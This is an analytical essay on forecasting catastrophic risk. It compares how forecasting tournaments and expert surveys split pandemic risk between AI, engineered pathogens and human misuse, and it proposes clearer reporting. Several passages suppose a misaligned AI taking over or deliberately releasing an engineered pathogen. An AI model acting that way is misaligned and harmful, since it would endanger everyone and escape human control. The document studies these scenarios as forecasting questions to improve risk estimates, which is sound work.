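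The forecasters who gave low figures made much the same point about motive that he later raised against his own argument. They thought biological weapons had little strategic value, because nobody can aim them reliably and states have other ways to kill. One wrote, "I’m struggling to see the incentive for a state to resort to biological weapons". Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want biological weapons as a deterrent, and that some groups want to kill everybody. Of these, only the groups that want to kill everybody don't care about strategic value.

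### One pandemic under two headings

Participants in the tournament estimated how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" and, separately, how likely engineered pathogens were to do so. On a plain reading, the same pandemic could count under both questions.

If an AI acting on its own aims released an engineered disease, the pandemic would clearly count both as engineered and as caused by AI. The teams that discussed AI treated this as a real possibility and listed biological weapons among the means an AI might use. The cult's pandemic would certainly count as engineered. Whether it also counted as caused by AI would depend, as with the Metaculus questions, on how much AI help each forecaster thought was required.

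Adding the AI and pathogen figures may therefore count some pandemics twice. The superforecasters' answers allow a partial check, because the institute also asked them about all causes together. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, both kinds of pathogen and other natural disasters add up to about 8 per cent for catastrophe and just under 0.5 per cent for extinction, below their all-cause medians of 9.05 and 1 per cent. If they had counted many events twice, the separate figures would probably have added up to more than the totals. But medians don't have to add up, and the totals could include dangers that had no question of their own.

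A survey after the tournament asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, if artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. This meant AI cheap and good enough to replace human labour entirely, or a comparable transformation of society. The median was 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for AI experts. These estimates avoid the problem of attribution because they cover a pandemic that killed everyone, whether a cult, a government or an AI had started it.

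The same people had earlier put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225 and 2 per cent. Hadshar and the institute compare those forecasts with the new answers and say that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. Part of that increase may come from the change of question, because only the later question counts every cause of extinction. The full group of superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1 per cent without assuming anything about AI.

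### Why the experts' forecasts don't fit together

In the biological forecasts, the experts rated engineered pathogens as much more dangerous than the superforecasters did. Williams found this odd, because the two groups gave fairly similar answers about the specific ways a disaster might begin.

| Expected number of events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An escape from a laboratory kills more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
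| A group outside government kills more than 1,000 with a biological weapon | 1 | 2 |
| A state kills more than 1,000 with a biological weapon | 1 | 1.4 |
| A group outside government kills more than 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| A state kills more than 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |

The last two rows are the hardest to understand. The median expert expected no biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave engineered pathogens a 3 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, by 2100.

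One explanation is that people didn't connect their answers. The questions about particular routes asked for an expected number of attacks, so someone who saw a 5 per cent chance of one attack should have written 0.05, but some may have written 0 because the most likely outcome was no attack. The later deadline also leaves fifty years in which the danger could grow.

The institute also suggests that the experts were worried about a route that no question covered, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organization without direct official ties to a government, and the experts may have assumed that this excluded AIs. The question about non-state actors did cover an attack by a cult that used AI, because a cult is a group.

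If this explanation is right, most of the extra risk the experts see comes from misalignment. A pandemic estimate can therefore include unstated risk from rogue AI as well as from misuse. Attributing all the AI-related risk in the experts' 3 per cent to terrorists would be as much of a mistake as leaving that risk out.

Accidents could explain the anomaly too. The tournament asked about laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people but had no separate question about one that kills millions. An expert who feared such an accident could have expressed that only in the overall figure for engineered pathogens. Without written reasons, readers can't tell from the numbers which of these explanations is correct.

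### Changing only what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute later used a design much better suited to measuring AI's contribution. Its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. More than half of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate.

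Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then made the same forecast again under different assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, with thirteen such scenarios in all. The median expert's answers included these:

| Assumption | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
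| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4 per cent |

The safeguards are that AI companies keep their most capable models private and resistant to tricks that get round their rules, and that the law requires companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they are forecast to remove almost nine-tenths of the increase. That forecast depends on every developer of a leading model complying, because a cult could instead use an equally capable model if one was free to download.

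In Ord's book and the tournament, a reader has to guess how much of the pandemic risk involves AI. Here the event stays the same and only the assumption about AI changes, so the difference between two answers is an estimate of what AI adds, and nobody has to decide whether AI was the "principal" or "direct" cause of any particular epidemic. A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is 1.2 percentage points, which would make AI responsible for four-fifths of the new total.

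The comparison is not perfectly clean. The 0.3 per cent is a forecast for the world as people expected it to be, so it already includes some chance that AI would be dangerous by then. Let *P* be the chance that AI reaches the virologists' level in time, and *r* the risk if it doesn't. A consistent forecaster's answers would satisfy

0.3 = *P* × 1.5 + (1 − *P*) × *r*

with the risks in percentages. If *P* is 10 per cent, *r* is about 0.17 per cent, and AI's real contribution is larger than the simple subtraction suggests. *P* can't be more than 20 per cent, because *r* would then be negative. The medians come from many people and needn't obey the equation exactly, but it fits with what they said about timing, since most thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030.

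Someone told to assume that AI will match leading virologists on one test by early 2026 will probably infer that AI is advancing quickly in general. The 1.5 per cent estimate may therefore include dangers from that wider progress as well as from the skill the test measures.

### The condition that came true early

AI reached the virologists' level within months of the survey. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that, as of April 2025, it could match the best team. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

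Taken literally, this means the median expert's forecast for 2028 should have risen from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But the test may have been easier for AI than the experts expected, which would make the result a weaker sign of danger. They probably assumed that any system able to match a team of virologists could also do many other things. Leading models have since moved well ahead of expert virologists on the same test, but results on other tests are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8 per cent on a separate test about laboratory procedures, where experts scored 54 per cent.

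A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't accept the literal reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. The trial's organizers first approached the institute in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The definition was slightly broader than before, also counting any outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage.

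These forecasters may not have known about o3's result, or they may have doubted that answering questions well makes anyone better at laboratory work. The median also doesn't show how much they disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

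Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent of people succeeded at the main laboratory tasks, 0.7 per cent if a quarter of those with AI succeeded, and 1.3 per cent if half did.

These three answers lie close to a straight line. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk, on top of a baseline of roughly 0.2 points that would remain if no novice succeeded. The baseline presumably covers accidents, governments and attackers who already have the skills. Because of it, a success rate ten times as high produces only about four times the risk. But forecasters didn't expect the success rate to rise that much soon. They predicted that 7 per cent of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

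By this measure, AI's expected contribution over the next few years is small, much smaller than the fivefold increase in the first study. But the measure covers only help for beginners. It leaves out state laboratories and experts who use AI to work faster, and the experts in the first study may have considered these too when they imagined an AI as good as the best virologists.

These forecasts also include epidemics that are not attacks. In the later survey, "human-caused" epidemics include those that start with an accidental escape from a laboratory. AI could make such accidents more common by encouraging more people to work with dangerous material, but accidents are not misuse. Neither survey gives a separate figure for deliberate release.

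### From 100,000 deaths to an existential catastrophe

The threshold of 100,000 deaths makes the forecasts easier to think about, but an event of that size would fall far short of ending civilization. Official counts put deaths from Covid-19 at more than seven million, about 70 times that threshold. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 800 million deaths, about 8,000 times the lower one.

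The existential risk from these epidemics also depends on the chance that one kills a tenth of humanity and the chance that humanity then never recovers. If each chance is 1 in 100, an annual risk of 1.5 per cent becomes an existential risk of 1.5 in a million a year. If a third of catastrophes on that scale are permanent, instead of 1 in 100, the same forecast of epidemics gives an existential risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. A third is roughly the share that the tournament's seven biorisk experts implied for extinction.

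AI might change the first of these probabilities as well as the number of epidemics. AI that helps beginners could lead to more outbreaks of known diseases, most of which would end well short of a global catastrophe. AI that helps experts develop new weapons might add very few outbreaks but make each one far deadlier. A forecast that counts every epidemic above 100,000 deaths equally would make the first kind of help look worse, even if the second contributed nearly all of the existential risk.

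## How the misuse share changes with the counting rule

If a cult starts a pandemic with AI's help, forecasters can attribute it to AI, to disease or to both. Few state the attribution rule they use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for AI risk, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In the cult's case, "causes" could mean at least three things.

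### Three attribution rules

Under an immediate-cause rule, forecasters assign deaths to whatever directly killed people. An Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament question, quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), was worded this way. It asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to be "the cause of death" for more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. Forecasters using this rule would count all the deaths in the cult's pandemic as biological and none as caused by AI. The rule is the easiest to apply after the event, because doctors can identify a virus even if nobody finds out what the cult asked its chatbot. But forecasters would assign no deaths to AI even if every attacker had learned the necessary skills from AI.

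Under an added-risk rule, AI's part is the risk in a world with AI minus the risk in the same world without it. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this when it asked experts to forecast the same epidemic under different assumptions about what AI could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a related test from one AI developer, which counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about with existing tools at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. A pandemic caused by a cult would count if no cult could cause one today. One caused by a state might not, even if AI made it more likely, because the state may already have the laboratories.

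The added-risk rule relies on a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody will ever observe. Its result also depends on the period compared. Suppose such attacks would become possible in 2100 without AI, and AI makes them possible in 2040. A forecaster comparing the two worlds up to 2050 will attribute nearly all the risk to AI, while one comparing them up to 2200 will attribute a much smaller share. Because the rule compares totals, it also subtracts any attacks that AI prevents. If AI improved vaccines so much that pandemics became rarer overall, its added risk would be negative, even if some cults' attacks had succeeded only because of AI.

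Under an any-use rule, the misuse share includes every pandemic in which the attackers used AI, however little it helped them. Investigators could apply this rule without working out what would have happened if the attackers had not used AI. But once every laboratory uses AI for routine work, nearly all engineered pandemics will count, even those in which AI made no difference.

The tournament dealt with a similar problem when it counted laboratory escapes, because investigators often can't establish where an outbreak began. Williams explains that a panel of experts would estimate the chance that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30 per cent chance would count as 0.3 of an event. Forecasters could treat AI the same way. If experts thought there was a 30 per cent chance that an attack would have failed without AI, 0.3 of that attack would count towards AI risk.

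### A hypothetical forecaster

The following figures are invented. A forecaster gives misaligned takeover a 10 per cent chance over the rest of the century and power-seizing misuse a 2 per cent chance. She puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 1 per cent in a world without AI and 3 per cent in one with it. In the world with AI, she expects attackers to use it in 80 per cent of these pandemics, so the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in which attackers use AI is 2.4 per cent.

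To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all these pandemics are deliberate attacks by people whose AI obeys them, and that nobody could seize lasting control of the world without AI. We also assume that at most one of the outcomes happens, so their probabilities can be added.

| Attribution rule | Pandemic risk assigned to AI | Total AI risk | Misuse as a share of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
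| Immediate cause | 0 points | 12 per cent | about 17 per cent |
| Added risk | 2 points | 14 per cent | about 29 per cent |
| Any use | 2.4 points | 14.4 per cent | about 31 per cent |

Misuse's share nearly doubles between the first row and the last, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout. The two lower rows differ by only 0.4 points. If AI prevents no attacks, that difference is the risk from attacks that used AI but would have succeeded without it. The gap would be much wider if AI became common in laboratories without helping attackers much. If the risk were 1 per cent without AI and 1.2 per cent with it, and attackers used AI in 80 per cent of cases, AI would account for 0.2 points under the added-risk rule and 0.96 under the any-use rule.

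The first row also depends on an inconsistency in how forecasters classify cases. They usually count a takeover under AI even if the AI kills most people with an engineered disease, because an AI planned it, but they count the cult's attack under disease, because a virus caused the deaths. This makes misuse look smaller than it would if they classified both cases by attacker or both by weapon. Suppose the AI uses an engineered disease to kill most people in 3 of the 10 points for misaligned takeover. A strict immediate-cause rule would move those 3 points to biology as well, so AI risk would fall to 9 per cent and misuse would make up about 22 per cent of it.

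### Omission and double counting

Each rule leaves a different amount of risk for a separate pandemic estimate to cover.

| Attribution rule | AI risk | Pandemic risk still to be counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | 12 | 3 | 15 per cent |
| Added risk | 14 | 1 | 15 per cent |
| Any use | 14.4 | 0.6 | 15 per cent |

The two figures always add up to 15 per cent if they come from the same row. Taking them from different rows gives the wrong total, and this can easily happen when one group of specialists estimates AI risk and another estimates pandemic risk. Adding 12 and 1 gives 13 per cent, which leaves out the 2 points of risk from pandemics that AI makes possible. Adding 14.4 and 3 gives 17.4 per cent because it counts 2.4 points twice.

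Published estimates can produce both errors. Carlsmith leaves misuse out of his figure for AI. Williams reports that many of the tournament's teams based their initial pandemic estimates on the historical record, in which a pathogen has killed more than 1 per cent of humanity in about 0.3 per cent of years. Several teams noted that this rate would imply a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. They then adjusted it for new technology, but a reader who added the unadjusted rate to Carlsmith's figure would leave AI-assisted attacks out of the total.

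Someone could make the opposite error, counting the same catastrophe twice, by adding the 5 per cent that experts on the 2026 panel gave to a catastrophe caused by AI to the 3 per cent that the tournament's biorisk experts gave to one caused by engineered pathogens. Both figures are for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The cult's pandemic counts towards the 3 per cent, and also towards the 5 per cent for any panel member who thought AI's help was enough to make AI the cause. Nobody can correct the sum without knowing how many members thought so.

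### Whether the defender argument explains a low share

Some people may give misuse little weight because they expect defenders with equally good AI to stop it. We can test this argument in the example by changing the forecaster's figures while keeping the added-risk rule, under which misuse's share is 29 per cent before any change.

Suppose she first considers only bids for control and concludes that defenders would stop every human attempt. Power-seizing misuse falls from 2 per cent to zero, and misuse's share falls to about 17 per cent. The remaining misuse is all destruction, which copying an attacker's strategy does nothing to prevent.

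But Christiano wrote about defenders who compete with an unaligned AI, so she should also consider how they would affect misaligned takeover. If defenders halved the risks of takeover and power-seizing misuse, takeover would fall to 5 per cent and power-seizing misuse to 1, while the added pandemics stayed at 2. Misuse would then make up 3 of 8 points, or about 38 per cent. Accounting for defenders can therefore raise the share of misuse, because they may remove a larger fraction of the takeover risk than of the misuse risk.

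To reduce the pandemic figure, she needs a separate reason to expect good protection, such as better vaccines or reliable screening of orders for genetic material. If protection stopped nine in ten of the added pandemics, they would fall from 2 points to 0.2, and misuse would make up about 18 per cent. She should make this change only if her original 3 per cent left such protection out, because a forecast for the world she expects already includes the protection she expects it to have.

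### Whether permanence explains it

She could get the same 18 per cent without expecting any more protection, by counting only permanent outcomes. If only one in ten of the added pandemics permanently ruins humanity's future, they again contribute 0.2 points to a total of 12.2. Misaligned takeover and power-seizing misuse keep their full weight because both are permanent by definition here.

Two forecasters who both say 18 per cent could therefore have very different expectations for the century. One might put the chance that AI will add a catastrophic pandemic at 0.2 per cent, while the other puts it at 2 per cent and thinks that each such pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people but that humanity would usually recover.

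Counting only permanent outcomes explains why destructive misuse gets so little weight in the example, where it drops from about 14 per cent of AI risk to less than 2 per cent. It doesn't explain the low weight given to misuse as a whole, because power-seizing misuse would still account for 2 of the remaining 12 points even if every pandemic were recoverable. The result also depends on the assumption about recovery. If a third of the added pandemics were permanent, about the share the tournament's biorisk experts implied for extinction, misuse would make up 21 per cent.

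*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that catastrophes in which people keep control of AI make up about 65 per cent of the total if recoverable ones count, and about 51 per cent if they don't. This category may include more than misuse, but its share falls, as the permanence explanation predicts. The drop is modest, and the category still makes up about half of the permanent risk.

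*Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post disputing a book's claim that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, is a stronger counterexample. It puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent, and the chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8 per cent. Both figures cover only permanent or near-total losses, yet the second makes up about three-quarters of the combined risk. It isn't an estimate of destructive misuse alone, because "other ways" could include a dictator taking permanent control as well as a cult causing extinction, and the two figures may not cover the same period. Still, the post shows that someone can count only irreversible outcomes and attribute most of the risk to misuse.

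The figure for misaligned takeover matters more than either explanation. If the hypothetical forecaster lowered her estimate of takeover from 10 to 2.6 per cent and still counted only permanent pandemics, misuse would rise from 18 to about 46 per cent of her total. A low share for misuse may therefore mean only that a forecaster is very worried about misalignment.

### Reasons that published allocations give

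Nobody seems to have published a numerical allocation that rates misuse low because of the aligned-defender argument. Shlegeris's point about offence-dominant abilities comes closest, but he attaches no numbers to it. Some of the 2026 panel expected protective laws, but these are a reason to predict fewer AI catastrophes of every kind, not just misuse. Williams writes that most of the tournament's forecasters expected technology to provide more ways to fight disease. They were relying on protection rather than an equal contest between attackers and defenders.

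Permanence appears more often, though usually as part of a definition. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* is the clearest case, because it gives figures before and after separating out the unrecoverable catastrophes. Martin similarly scores plausibility and severity separately, but he doesn't compare misuse with misalignment. Ord's figures and the survey by Clarke and his colleagues cover only existential catastrophes, which are permanent by definition. Neither presents permanence as a reason for giving misuse a small share, and in the survey misuse received about as large a share as each kind of misalignment.

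Carlsmith gives neither reason. He says there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe, and that he isn't comparing work on this risk with work on other issues. He concentrates on power-seeking systems because, he argues, they would actively resist people's efforts to stop them, whereas nuclear contamination isn't trying to spread. This is a good reason to study such systems separately, but it is little evidence of how likely a cult is to cause a pandemic, since the cult would also be trying to defeat its opponents, at least until the release. Christiano applied something like the immediate-cause rule when he described the deaths in his 2023 breakdown, and Amodei gives no allocation.

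Technical difficulty is another possible reason to give destructive misuse a low weight. *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes the argument that misuse of biology poses no existential risk in the near term because synthetic biology is much harder than people assume. Someone who accepts that argument will keep the weight low even if defenders are weak and every outcome counts. However, the argument is about today's attackers and fairly limited AI, and the same discussion treats much more capable systems as a large risk through many routes.

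Leaving out other risks can also raise the misuse share. The developer with the "net new" test omitted loss of control from its framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no justification for the omission. Anyone who took the framework as a complete list of dangers would conclude that misuse was nearly all of the risk.

### What a forecaster should report

A single percentage for "AI risk" can't answer most of the questions raised by the example. Five things need to be stated separately.

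- The actor. A forecaster should say whether people or an AI began the attack, and whether the people were a state or a small group. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended", so a malfunction is no guide to which category applies.

- The outcome. This means who, if anyone, has lasting control afterwards, whatever the attackers intended.

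- The threshold, including the date. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, while Sienicki and Sienicki require that nobody is left. The philosopher Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that even "existential catastrophe" has no uniform meaning. The choice can change who seems to disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned and sceptical groups were much closer on broad, long-term harms than on existential catastrophe by 2100. The forecaster should also give the chance that humanity fails to recover, so that readers can count recoverable disasters or leave them out.

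- The attribution rule. It is enough to give the risk without AI, the risk with AI and the share of cases in which attackers use it. From the hypothetical forecaster's 1 per cent, 3 per cent and 80 per cent, a reader can work out AI's part under all three rules.

- The assumed safeguards. The tournament asked for forecasts that took everything into account, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt, and Williams suggests asking for separate forecasts under different policies. By the figures in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, two people who agree completely about what AI can do for an attacker could still report very different annual risks, one of 1.5 per cent and the other close to the 0.3 per cent baseline, because only the second assumes screening of genetic orders and safeguards on AI models.
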